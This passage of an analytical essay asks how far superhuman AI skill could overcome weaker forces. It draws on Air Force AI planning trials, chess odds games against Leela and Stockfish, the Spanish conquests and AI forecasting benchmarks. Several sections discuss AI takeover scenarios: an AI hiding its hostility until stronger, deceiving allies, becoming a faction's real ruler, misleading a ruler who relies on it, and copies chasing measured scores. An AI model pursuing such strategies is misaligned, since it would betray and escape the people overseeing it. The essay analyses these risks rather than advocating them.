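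The second experiment, in the summer, was about choosing aircraft and weapons for a given target. Six companies and an Air Force team spent two weeks building tools, and then crews with the tools competed against crews without them. According to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software produced ten plans in about eight seconds, while human operators took 16 minutes to produce three. Some of the software's plans would not have worked. A general involved in the experiment gave the example of choosing an infrared-guided weapon without allowing for cloud.

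The U.S. Air Force's official release, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, gives a more favourable account. It reports that the software was as accurate as people, and that two of the companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. In one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90 percent.

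In the third experiment, in September, American, Canadian and British personnel drew up whole courses of action for problems such as planning an air strike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) gives the results for the Air Force. People typically took around 19 minutes, and evaluators judged 48 percent of their plans viable and tactically valid. The AI tools could produce a plan in under a minute, and 97 percent of the best tool's plans met the same standard.

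That comparison favours the machines, since it sets the best of several tools against the typical human result. The officer who led the project listed further caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers had deliberately taken the participants outside their normal training and put them under stress. One participant was a junior airman with no experience of electronic warfare. Both people and machines received about 20 pages of briefing documents, but the company behind the winning tool had reformatted every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance so that its software could use them. People also had to simulate the effects of weather by hand, after weather had caused problems for the software in the second experiment.

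Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the process would take just over four hours, and doing this one in a minute would save 18 minutes. Developers could write software for the other 12 steps, though none of the tools in the experiment was ready for operational use.

The DASH results are good evidence that machines can already remove some planning losses, especially those caused by haste and forgetfulness. They are weak evidence about control, because a plan that an evaluator finds valid on paper may still fail when the enemy responds. Even a perfect plan for the Iraqi brigade at 73 Easting would also have needed crews to dig the pits and observers to send the warning.

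### What copying would change

The ability to copy a trained system is probably a bigger advantage than faster planning. American advisers in Vietnam went home soon after learning their jobs, but an AI instance that had learned how a district worked could stay there indefinitely. Its operator could also copy it, and each copy would begin with everything the original knew.

AI instances could avoid other common failures of organisation. If they shared a memory, a warning that reached one could reach all the others, as long as the communication links held. In the third DASH experiment, people under pressure forgot or misremembered parts of the briefing, and the best tools did not. A human officer may also hide a defeat from a superior who punishes bad news. An AI subordinate might have no career to protect, and so less reason to hide one.

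That last advantage depends on how developers train the subordinates. American commanders in Vietnam pursued high body counts because the army judged them by body counts. An AI trained to raise a measured score might pursue it in much the same way, even if it didn't care about promotion. Copying that AI would then spread the same bad habit through the whole organisation.

The number of copies could be very large. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind estimate that effective compute, which combines hardware growth with algorithmic improvements, rises about tenfold a year. If this continued for ten years, there would be enough effective compute to run ten billion instances for each one running today, which is more than the number of people alive. They list large collectives of AI agents as one of four possible routes to superintelligence, which they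 informally describe as a system more capable than large organisations of people.

They also explain why the real number might be much lower. More capable systems may each need far more computing power, and developers may use much of the added computing power for research. In cyber-defence and other adversarial fields, both sides would have an incentive to use more AI as it got cheaper. Likewise in war, a government that could field a million AI staff officers would gain less control from them if its opponent could do the same.

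Copies also repeat one another's mistakes. If the software that didn't account for the clouds had been planning for every squadron in an air force, every squadron might have chosen the wrong weapon on the same day. Human planners tend to make different mistakes from one another, so a colleague may notice. But an engineer can correct every copy of the software at once, whereas an army has to retrain its officers. The single change in the second DASH experiment would have improved thousands of recommendations.

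### Do copies share aims?

Thieu crippled his army by coup-proofing it, because his generals wanted his job. The hope that an AI organisation would avoid coup-proofing assumes that its subordinates would be loyal. An AI might seem to have nothing to fear from subordinates that were copies of itself, because they would want whatever it wanted.

But wanting the same thing can lead to conflict, as when two princes each want to be king. Copies of an AI would share its aim, but this gives them a common interest only if the aim does not refer to the copy that holds it. Copies that wanted a certain outcome in the world, no matter who brought it about, would agree on what to aim for. If each copy wanted to keep itself running, or to finish its own assignment, they could end up competing for the same computers.

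Copies may also diverge after they start work. If one spends a year negotiating with an ally while another prepares for war, they will have different information and may disagree about what to do, even if they still value the same things. Further training could change their values. An opponent might tamper with some copies, and the others would then need a way to tell which ones they could still trust.

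METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents had coordinated with one another on a large scale in July. If agents can do this, disorganisation alone may not stop them from acting together. But even close cooperation on one task would be limited evidence about whether agents would stay united for years with power at stake.

An AI that could not be sure its copies were loyal would face something like Thieu's choice. It could give them wide authority and let them share information freely, which would make them more effective but also make a rebellion easier. Or it could limit what each copy knew and check its decisions centrally, and lose some of the speed and shared memory that made copying attractive. Unlike Thieu, it might be able to inspect a copy's memory or restore an earlier version, but it is uncertain how well this would work, particularly against a copy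 as capable as the inspector.

### Working through human organisations

As long as an AI relies on people to carry out its plans, their organisations limit what it can do. At the Battle of 73 Easting, 85 percent of the American cavalry's shots hit their targets. That accuracy came from training the crews, and a headquarters with a better plan could not have produced it quickly. An AI could improve an army's training programme, but the South Vietnamese commanders who found excuses to avoid the American programme could have avoided the AI's as well.

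People may also switch the system off. The War Zone describes an earlier trial of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot turned the tool off because he was convinced it would endanger him. Such distrust may fade as the tools improve. One lieutenant who began the third DASH experiment as a sceptic came to see the software's plans as a solid starting point, although she estimated some were only "about 80% solutions".

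A ruler's distrust is less likely to fade, because a more capable system gives him more to fear. Rulers who worry about coups are wary of officers who are competent, communicate widely and have the troops' confidence. A superhuman planner that ran the army's communications would have all three traits. The ruler would have the same reasons to divide its authority, restrict what it knew and set rivals to watch it. Its advice would then be worse or reach fewer people.

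AI might instead ease the ruler's dilemma by watching the officers for him. If it could detect plots reliably, he could safely promote talented commanders and let them train, and his army would improve. He would then depend on the system for information about which officers were loyal. It could mislead him, so he would need a way to check it that did not rely on its own reports.

A government that fears a coup might compromise as South Vietnam's did with its 1st Division. Saigon tolerated a competent force near the northern border, where it was most needed and least able to stage a coup. A government might likewise let an AI run air defence or supply on a distant front but keep it away from the troops around the capital.

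## How far can skill make up for weaker forces?

The computer reruns of 73 Easting varied skill and equipment separately, but for only one battle. Chess players have long done something similar by playing at *odds*, where the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. People now play odds games against programs far stronger than any human, and the results show how much extra material a person needs to make up for the gap in skill.

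### An amateur against Stockfish

In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tested how far skill can make up for weaker forces by playing against Stockfish 14, a leading chess program with an estimated rating of 3549. Titotal's rating was about 1100, and a chess master's is about 2200. In an even game, the rating formula gave titotal roughly one chance in 1.3 million.

When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal won the first three games and lost only one of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games and lost two. Without one rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal needed about 30 more games to win one. titotal also played a few games against Stockfish with only a knight missing, and found them hopeless.

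By the usual count a queen is worth nine points, a rook five, a bishop or knight three and a pawn one, so each side normally starts with 39. Without its queen, Stockfish started with 30. The amateur, titotal, planned to avoid risks and trade pieces at every opportunity. Once all the bishops and knights had gone, titotal led 27 to 18, so a 30 percent advantage had grown to 50 percent, and Stockfish had fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was worth much less than five points in practice, because a rook usually sits in a corner until late in the game. By the time titotal could use it, Stockfish had often won back most of the difference.

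A player also needs some skill to benefit from extra material. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to a player near international master level, one rank below grandmaster. For an average eight-year-old, who will soon lose a piece by mistake, the knight might be worth 50 points.

Titotal concludes from these games that some resource imbalances are too large for any intelligence to overcome. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have an advantage equivalent to an extra queen.

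### Programs that expect mistakes

Stockfish was a poor choice of opponent for this experiment. It picks the move that does best against the best replies, which works well in an even game. But when it is missing a queen, every move loses against the best replies, so it has little reason to prefer the one that a person would find hardest to answer. The forum thread *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024) includes an example in which one move gives up a rook and another allows a checkmate that even a grandmaster might miss. Both moves lose against perfect play, but the second is the better choice against a person.

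Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess project, has built programs that play this way. Lichess' *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes them retreating a knight to avoid a trade, even though this worsens their position, and choosing pawn formations that people have little experience with. An opponent as strong as Leela would probably punish such moves, but humans often fail to.

Two matches in which the chess engine Leela started without a knight show how much a specialised network matters. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025), the grandmaster David Navara played a version with a standard network in March 2024. In the games with three minutes a player plus two seconds a move, he won four, drew one and lost one. In December, Awonder Liang, a grandmaster with almost the same rating, played a version with a specialised network. At the same speed, he won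 none, drew four and lost six.

*Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) explains that the specialised network had learned from games against a program that imitated strong human play. The network also beat the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman by 14 wins to two, with two draws, when he had 15 minutes plus ten seconds a move. In May 2025, Hikaru Nakamura, then ranked second in the world, lost 14–2 at knight odds in blitz, fast chess in which each player has only a few minutes (*Man and machine*, The Spectator, 2025).

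Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) put Leela's playing strength at 2000 to 2700 even when it started without its queen, depending on how much time its human opponents had. That is well above titotal's level, so the 90 percent success rate against Stockfish greatly overstated how much an extra queen helps an amateur.

Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, shows why more calculation alone does not solve the problem. A chess program searches by exploring possible moves and replies. The longer an ordinary search runs, the more it concentrates on the opponent's best replies, so it plans against an ever stronger opponent. Joshi's method stops improving the opponent's replies after a set number of visits to a position. It then keeps sampling from the same mixture of good and poor replies, while the search for the program's own moves continues to improve. Joshi tested both methods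 at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

With ordinary search, the program won fewer games when it searched 20,000 positions than when it searched 800. When it used a model of the opponent that allowed for mistakes, more search kept helping. Some of what looks like superior skill in these games is therefore better information about the opponent.

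### Why the human's mistakes decide the game

Chess has no dice and no hidden pieces, so every position has a fixed result if both sides play perfectly. A player in a lost position therefore cannot get even a draw against a perfect opponent, however good the player is. Against a person, the same player can still win by making the opponent more likely to make mistakes.

Suppose Leela needs one serious mistake to get back into a game that lasts 70 moves, and the human has the same chance *p* of making one on each move. The chance of at least one mistake is:

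1 − (1 − p)^70

This comes to about 76 percent if p is 2 percent, and about 30 percent if p is 0.5 percent. Complicated positions raise p, while trading pieces lowers it and usually shortens the game, which is why titotal traded pieces and Leela avoids trades.

More time to think also lowers p. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports on 31 games played at rook odds in November 2025 by 17 players with an average rating of 2166. The players had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, while Leela played at blitz speed. Leela won 18 games, drew eight and lost five, so the humans scored 29 percent, counting draws as half. Top-50 grandmasters with an average rating of 2714 had scored 25 percent at the same odds in blitz. The extra time made up for the roughly 550-point rating gap between the two groups.

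Winning still required near-perfect play. Nobody in Jerusalem won a game with an accuracy score below 97 percent, and some players lost with scores above 90. Leela Chess Zero estimates that with this much time a player rated about 2400 would break even at rook odds, and one rated about 2600 at knight odds.

With a larger handicap, even the best players come close to the point where skill is no longer enough. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a challenge in which Leela gave up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. It scored over 86 percent in the first 300 games against strong players, who mostly had three minutes each. The organiser then gave players an extra second per move. Several grandmasters still failed, but Jeffery Xiong, who has a blitz rating above 2700, eventually beat Leela 20–14. He said that practising against it at full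 queen odds had helped.

The value of skill depends on the opponent's mistakes, as it did at 73 Easting. In the sorting test, a missing queen can therefore be an insurmountable structural limit against one opponent but a minor inconvenience against another.

### A game that no one can always win

War differs from chess because each side can hide its moves. Suppose an attacker can use a northern or a southern pass, and the defender has enough reserves to hold only one. The attack succeeds if it meets no reserves. If the defender secretly tosses a coin to decide which pass to hold, and the attacker goes north with probability *q*, the chance of success is:

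q × ½ + (1 − q) × ½ = ½

Whatever the value of q, even a perfect attacker should expect to lose about 50 out of 100 rounds. Game theorists call a randomised choice like the defender's a *mixed strategy*.

The attacker can do better if the defender is predictable. If the defender holds the northern pass 70 percent of the time, an attacker who notices and always goes south will win 70 percent of the rounds. People are often bad at being random, so a superhuman strategist might find many such patterns. But the defender can choose a pass by tossing a fair coin, and no amount of intelligence can predict a fair toss from earlier ones.

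The more reserves the defender has, the less often the attacker wins. With four passes and enough reserves to cover three, the defender can choose at random which one to leave open, and even the best attacker will succeed only a quarter of the time. An attacker who could see where the reserves had gone would win every round, but that would take a spy or a surveillance drone. Choosing at random also helps only if the defender knows about all the passes.

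### Weisiger and the German gamble of 1940

The political scientist Alex Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, applies this reasoning to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's. Because armies learn to avoid being predictable, he expects even a perfect intelligence to lose a significant share of the time.

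His main example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. Germany attacked through Belgium and the Netherlands, where the Allies expected the main attack, but sent its strongest tank forces through the forested Ardennes farther south. Near Sedan, about 60,000 Germans with 771 tanks met 20,000 French soldiers with 300 tanks. That same week, the French stopped a German tank attack near Gembloux in Belgium, where they had sent some of their best troops. The German plan succeeded largely because it gave Germany superior numbers at the place that mattered most.

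Weisiger stresses how easily the plan could have failed. If the Allied commanders had understood it sooner and moved forces towards the Ardennes, they could have cut off and surrounded the attackers. An AGI might have identified the best available plan, but it would still have been risky. Chance also affected the choice of plan, since Germany moved its main effort to the Ardennes after papers describing an earlier version fell into Belgian hands.

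The risk grows when a campaign depends on several gambles in a row. If each of four independent gambles has a 70 percent chance of success, all four will succeed only 24 percent of the time. A better strategist who raised each chance to 90 percent would raise the chance of winning all four to 66 percent, but would still lose about one campaign in three.

Surprise also needs enough force behind it. Hitler attacked through the Ardennes again in December 1944, hoping to reach Antwerp. His senior commanders in the area thought Germany lacked the resources to reach it. One of them, Walter Model, drew up a less ambitious plan, but Hitler kept his own. The attack surprised the Allies but never got near Antwerp.

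Weisiger thinks an AGI could find the way through with the fewest losses against an army that has spread out, taken cover and kept reserves, much as Biddle recommends, but that getting through would still be "far from free". He takes the advantage of speed more seriously, because fast-moving drone swarms might overwhelm defences that slower attackers could not. But he points out that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and nets. An army that keeps losing its machines can advance only as fast as its factories replace them.

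These arguments concern competent opponents who have had time to prepare. Weisiger expects the gap to grow between armies that use AI well and those that are poorly prepared. He also thinks an AGI would most plausibly outperform people by a wide margin in cyber operations, although he expects disconnecting critical systems from outside networks to limit the damage.

Weisiger also warns that a military AGI might have blind spots that enemies could exploit. Chess programs have them. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to use them. A beginner can see that the game is a draw, but Stockfish rates White as winning. Such positions are rare, though, and Stockfish still beats everyone. An opponent can exploit a blind spot only by steering the contest towards it, and only until the developers fix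 it.

### Cortés and Pizarro

The Spanish conquests of Mexico and Peru seem to show skill overcoming far greater odds. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues that they make a takeover by a small AI more plausible. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. Two years later he and his allies captured Tenochtitlan, the Aztec capital, which had more than 200,000 inhabitants. Francisco Pizarro entered the Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers. He promised to meet the emperor in peace, seized him at the meeting, and gave orders through him.

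Kokotajlo, who says he is not a historian, thinks Spanish weapons were better but not overwhelmingly so. He doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had trained them to use his equipment and then left. He guesses that the missing factor was strategic and diplomatic cunning, which the Spaniards had gained from earlier conquests.

The 500 men did not capture Tenochtitlan by themselves. By Kokotajlo's own figures, the final assault involved about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, so the Spaniards were around 1 percent of the force. According to an Oxford University Press article (2021), the historian Matthew Restall counts the story of 500 Spaniards toppling an empire among the myths of the conquest. In Mexico News Daily's *Historian's book strives to better understand Mexico's Spanish invaders*, the historian Fernando Cervantes says the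 Europeans could not have conquered Mexico or Peru on their own, but he credits Cortés with seeing that Tenochtitlan depended on imported supplies and could be starved.

Kokotajlo accepts that allies were crucial and treats winning them as part of the Spaniards' skill. But some of that skill belonged to the allies. The archaeologist David Carballo says in Discover's *The Fall of the Aztec Empire* that native people coached Cortés throughout. The Totonac, who resented Aztec tax collectors, told him about the Tlaxcalans, enemies of the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards for about 20 days before making a truce, and hoped to raise their kingdom's standing.

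Spanish records make it harder to divide credit for the conquest between the Spaniards and their native allies. *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* explains that Spaniards who petitioned the crown deliberately understated how many native soldiers had fought beside them. The Tlaxcalans, who also had a reason to exaggerate, answered with their own account, in which they rescued Cortés during the siege. But the Spaniards later broke their treaties and took control of the whole region, so they evidently got more from the alliance than the Tlaxcalans did.

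Disease also helped the Spaniards. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final assault, killing people on all sides, and the Inca empire was suffering from a plague and a civil war when Pizarro arrived. The origin of the Mexican epidemic is unclear, and EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* considers it unlikely that Cortés's ships brought it. Nobody planned the epidemic, so the advantage it gave the Spaniards was luck rather than strategy. After critics raised the point, Kokotajlo added that such conquests might happen only "in times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the caveat after reading three long histories.

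His best evidence against disease as the explanation is Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers. He had no help from disease, and some of his enemies had more cannons. But Afonso had excellent ships and support from home, and he wanted only to hold ports, a much smaller goal than ruling an empire.

In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings new allies for the next fight. He also estimates that six to twelve other expeditions wandered the Americas, found little and died of starvation or other causes. Cortés and Pizarro nearly met the same fate. Anyone who studies only the successful expeditions will therefore underestimate how much luck they needed.

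The conquests show that a small group can gain control of a much larger society without first matching its resources. They are weaker evidence that skill alone was enough, because the Spaniards also brought new weapons and faced rulers who had many enemies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might similarly start as an adviser to one human faction and end up as its real ruler. For that to work, the faction would have to want the AI's help and fail to foresee or prevent the betrayal.

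### What a board game leaves out

A chess player who starts without a queen has to play anyway, but a weak AI might cooperate with people and gather resources until it had a better chance. One of titotal's readers objects that a hostile AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest, so people might never get to use their advantage. Waiting is also risky, since people might replace the AI or build a stronger rival in the meantime.

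Deception can give a clever strategist an advantage that chess does not allow, because both chess players can see the whole board. Neither the Inca emperor nor the Tlaxcalans knew what the Spaniards would eventually do. A strategist can also recruit from other groups, as Cortés did for nearly all of his army in Mexico, while chess pieces never change sides. But people facing an AI can recruit as well, and titotal suggests that they might defeat a very intelligent AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they could control.

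People could also attack the hostile AI's computers or cut off their electricity, whereas the rules of chess don't allow a player to attack the opponent directly. How much this would protect people depends on whether they could find every copy of the AI in time.

A side that only wants to stop a takeover, such as a government, may need only a draw, because holding out indefinitely would achieve its aim. Players in the queen-for-knight challenge found draws fairly easy to get, because Leela would generally allow a repetition of moves when it was far behind, although they could not win the prize by drawing.

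Leela's odds programs had also played more than a million games by December 2025, and their developers could adjust them after watching people win. An AI seeking control of a country could study history and run simulations, but it could not replay the same contest against the same people thousands of times. It might mispredict how they would respond, and it might discover the error only after committing itself.

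## What can no strategist foresee or hurry?

An AI may mispredict how people will respond because it reasoned badly or because it had no way to do better. Sometimes nobody has collected the information it would need, such as how many losses an enemy government will accept before it gives up. Some outcomes, like the weather over a battlefield two months from now, depend so much on tiny details that no one could measure them precisely enough to predict the result. Some tests also take a fixed time, so nobody can find out in a week whether a vaccine still protects people after a year.

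A government can collect missing information by sending spies or by making an offer and watching the reply. This takes time, and the enemy may not yet have decided how much it will bear. Under the sorting test, losses from a lack of information or time count as structural, though a better instrument would remove some of them.

### Friction

In *On War* (1832), the Prussian officer Carl von Clausewitz used the word *friction* for the many small difficulties that make real war different from war on paper. He compared it to the troubles of a traveller who expects to finish a journey easily before nightfall, then finds no fresh horses and bad roads, and is glad to arrive at all. In war, fog can hide the enemy from a gun crew, or rain can delay a battalion. Any one of a battalion's many members can also hold it up.

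Small difficulties add up. If a plan needs 50 separate things to go right, and each has a 99 percent chance, the whole plan will work only about 60 percent of the time. If each chance were 99.9 percent, it would work about 95 percent of the time. Better organisation can therefore remove a lot of friction, and Clausewitz thought that experience of war reduced it. An AI staff that forgot nothing might reduce it further, but it could not prevent difficulties such as rain on the road.

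Clausewitz also warned that reports in war are often false or contradictory. A better reasoner could judge more accurately which ones to believe, but it would still have to guess what was in a valley that no scout had visited.

### Telling skill from luck

*Is Strategy an Illusion?* (2000), by the political scientist Richard Betts, collects the main objections to the idea of strategy, which he defines as the plan that connects military means to political ends. One objection is that people call a gamble brilliant or reckless only after they know how it turned out. In 1940 Winston Churchill kept Britain in the war after the fall of France, partly because he hoped that the United States would join and that Germany's economy would weaken. Germany's economy held up for years, and Britain's position improved greatly because Hitler chose to invade the Soviet Union. Churchill's decision looks wise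 now, but it is hard to say how good a bet it was at the time.

Suppose 1,000 equally able generals each fight five battles, with an even chance of winning each one. About 31 of them will win all five, and historians may study those 31 to explain their success, though only luck set them apart. If a good general wins 60 percent of evenly matched battles instead of 50 percent, an ordinary statistical test would need about 150 battles to have a good chance of detecting the difference, far more than any general fights.

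The same problem would affect anyone trying to judge a superhuman strategist. A government that followed an AI's advice in three crises and did well each time would have learned little about whether the advice was good. The AI also could not easily learn from so few outcomes which of its own methods worked.

Betts accepted that events often escape the planner's control, but he did not conclude that strategy is always an illusion. If events always escaped control, nobody would have a reason to expect any use of force to achieve its purpose. He favoured simple plans because they have fewer parts that can fail.

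### Small errors that grow

In some systems, called *chaotic*, a tiny difference at the start grows exponentially. Weather is the best-known example. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once the error has grown about 1,000-fold. That takes ten doublings, or 20 days. With instruments 1,000 times more precise, the forecast would last 40 days, and another thousandfold improvement would extend it to 60.

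Each large improvement in measurement therefore extends the forecast by the same modest amount of time. More intelligence helps only if the forecaster was using the measurements badly. No instrument can measure everything exactly, and quantum physics limits precision even for single particles.

Chaotic systems are still predictable in some ways. Nobody can forecast the temperature in Moscow on a particular day next January, but that day will almost certainly be colder than a day in July. Politics may work similarly, although nobody has shown that wars or elections are chaotic in the mathematical sense. In June 1914, Archduke Franz Ferdinand's driver took a wrong turn in Sarajevo and stopped close to an assassin. No intelligence service could have predicted that turn a month earlier, but a good analyst might have seen that Europe's alliances could escalate a local crisis into a general war.

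### How good are AI forecasters?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that much of the error in forecasting geopolitical events is unavoidable, and that trained people are already close to the limit. They therefore made a testable prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They predicted the same about persuading people to act against their own interests.

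AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that some error is unavoidable but that there is no reason why the limit should be at the human level. The psychologist Philip Tetlock identified a small group, known as *superforecasters*, who did much better than the professional pundits whom an observer in 1980 might have thought were the best possible forecasters. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters judged events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. Most people are evidently far from the limit, though the best could still be near it.

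Professional forecasters had a clear lead over AI until recently. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares bots with a selected group of professionals. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 (95 percent confidence interval 11.4 to 28.6). In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) reported that the professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

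Some developers had already claimed to match the best human forecasters. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) reported results statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In July 2026 the institute reached a similar conclusion about several newer systems in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The test comparing the top system, from Cassi AI, with the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41. If the two were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 41 percent of the time. For systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the p-values were between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests found no clear difference, but they don't show that the systems and the superforecasters are equally accurate.

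The human baseline was also weak. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and extrapolated statistically to compare them with the newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, although research shows that forecasters do better in teams. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, but Narayanan and Kapoor were thinking specifically of teams.

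Good Judgment also asks whether the systems were copying market prices. Some ForecastBench questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price serves as a forecast. Forecasts from GPT-4.5, an earlier model, correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, checked the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by 11 August. Among those with enough finished questions, 442 did worse than the market price they were given, and none reliably beat it after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi AI's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. A market price combines the judgments of many people, and perhaps by now of many bots, so this result fits the prediction that AI would struggle to beat a well-organised group.

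AI has advanced faster in forecasting competitions. In the spring 2026 Metaculus Cup, people finished first and second and a bot from the company Preseen came third, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* on Astral Codex Ten. Alexander estimated in July that the best bots would score about 31 on Metaculus's scale, against 36 for top professionals. At the time, Metaculus users saw a 15 percent chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. On 5 September, AI systems took first, second and fifth place among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth, Hindustan Times reports.

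A Cup has only about fifty questions, so Betts's problem of luck applies here too. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with Preseen calls such results closer to "exhibition results" than to strict head-to-head contests. Together, the tournaments and benchmarks support the claim that the best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best individual people on standard questions. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction could still be true, because refuting it would require an AI to beat a trained team with software tools by a clear margin on geopolitical questions, and none of these contests tested that. But the recent rate of improvement makes the prediction look much less safe than it did in 2025.

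### What equal accuracy would still change

An AI forecaster no more accurate than the best people would still be faster and cheaper. One of the systems that Astral Codex Ten tried took five minutes and $8 to estimate the chance that American respiratory infections would halve by 2040. Its estimate was 7 percent, while another company's system gave 8.8 percent and a human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 percent. A team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A strategist with an AI forecaster could ask about thousands of possible developments instead of a few.

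Much of this advantage comes from reading documents that few others have time to read. Telling the Future describes Preseen's system reading Amharic election results in Ethiopian government documents and following Vatican newsletters for the Pope's travel plans. All of that information had already been published, but an AI could not look up how a president would react to an ultimatum that nobody had yet delivered.

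The advantage also shrinks when others have it. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. He told Scott Alexander he could not do it again, partly because his AI had taken most of the easy money and partly because similar AIs were now competing for the rest. Governments can buy these systems too. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, the forecasting company Mantic has worked for the British government.

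Most of these tests also leave out conditional forecasts, the kind a strategist needs most. Deciding whether to blockade a port, for example, requires forecasting what will happen if the blockade goes ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts in the field thought the systems had since improved but were still behind top superforecasters.

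Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead a planner. Governments that ask for a ceasefire often go on to lose the war, because they tend to ask when they are already losing. An AI that learned this pattern might advise against asking, even though the request did not cause the defeat. A planner needs to know what its own action would change. Forecasting tournaments can rarely score forecasts of that, because nobody sees what would have happened otherwise.

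Long-range forecasts are hard to judge because finding out how well AI predicts events ten years ahead means waiting for most of those ten years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that the ForecastBench questions with known answers when it was written were mostly those with the shortest horizons.

### A model of how much skill speeds things up

Waiting for results also limits how fast an actor can acquire new knowledge. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, offers a simple model of this limit. An agent has a pool of options to test, and a share *r* of them are productive. With probability *b*, its skill at selection leads it to the best productive option. The rest of the time it picks at random and succeeds with probability r. Its chance of making a productive choice is therefore:

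b + (1 − b)r

If every test takes equally long and the pool stays the same, an agent that is twice as likely to choose well needs half as long, on average, to find its next productive option. The speedup from greater skill is the ratio of the two agents' chances:

| Share of productive options (r) | Chance at b = 0.9 | Chance at b = 0.1 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 95% | 55% | 1.7 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 19% | 4.8 |
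| 0.01 | 90.1% | 10.9% | 8.3 |
| Close to 0 | 90% | 10% | Close to 9 |

Skill adds little when half the options work, because even a poor chooser soon finds one. It matters most when nearly all options fail, but the speedup never exceeds 9, the ratio of the two values of b.

Luuk then simulated agents exploring 100 linked questions. The agents could test some questions only after confirming others, and most settings included many useless options. Luuk ran each setting 100 times and measured how long the agents took to make every gain they could find. A test took one unit of time in the digital settings and 100 in the physical settings.

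| Setting | Time at b = 0.1 | Time at b = 0.9 | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most answers known, no useless options | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most answers known, three useless options for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital, with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical, with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

The more skilled agent had almost the same relative advantage in the digital and physical settings. But it needed 10.5 units of time in the digital setting and 979 in the physical one, where even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902. Luuk concludes that an AI could be far quicker than people at physical research and still take months or years to do it.

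The authorisations represent rules such as requiring several officials to approve an action. In the digital setting, they applied to ten important options, and each took as long as 20 ordinary tests. They cut the skilled agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent had wasted very little time, so compulsory waits made up a large part of its total time. It also put off the slow options and ended up facing them all together.

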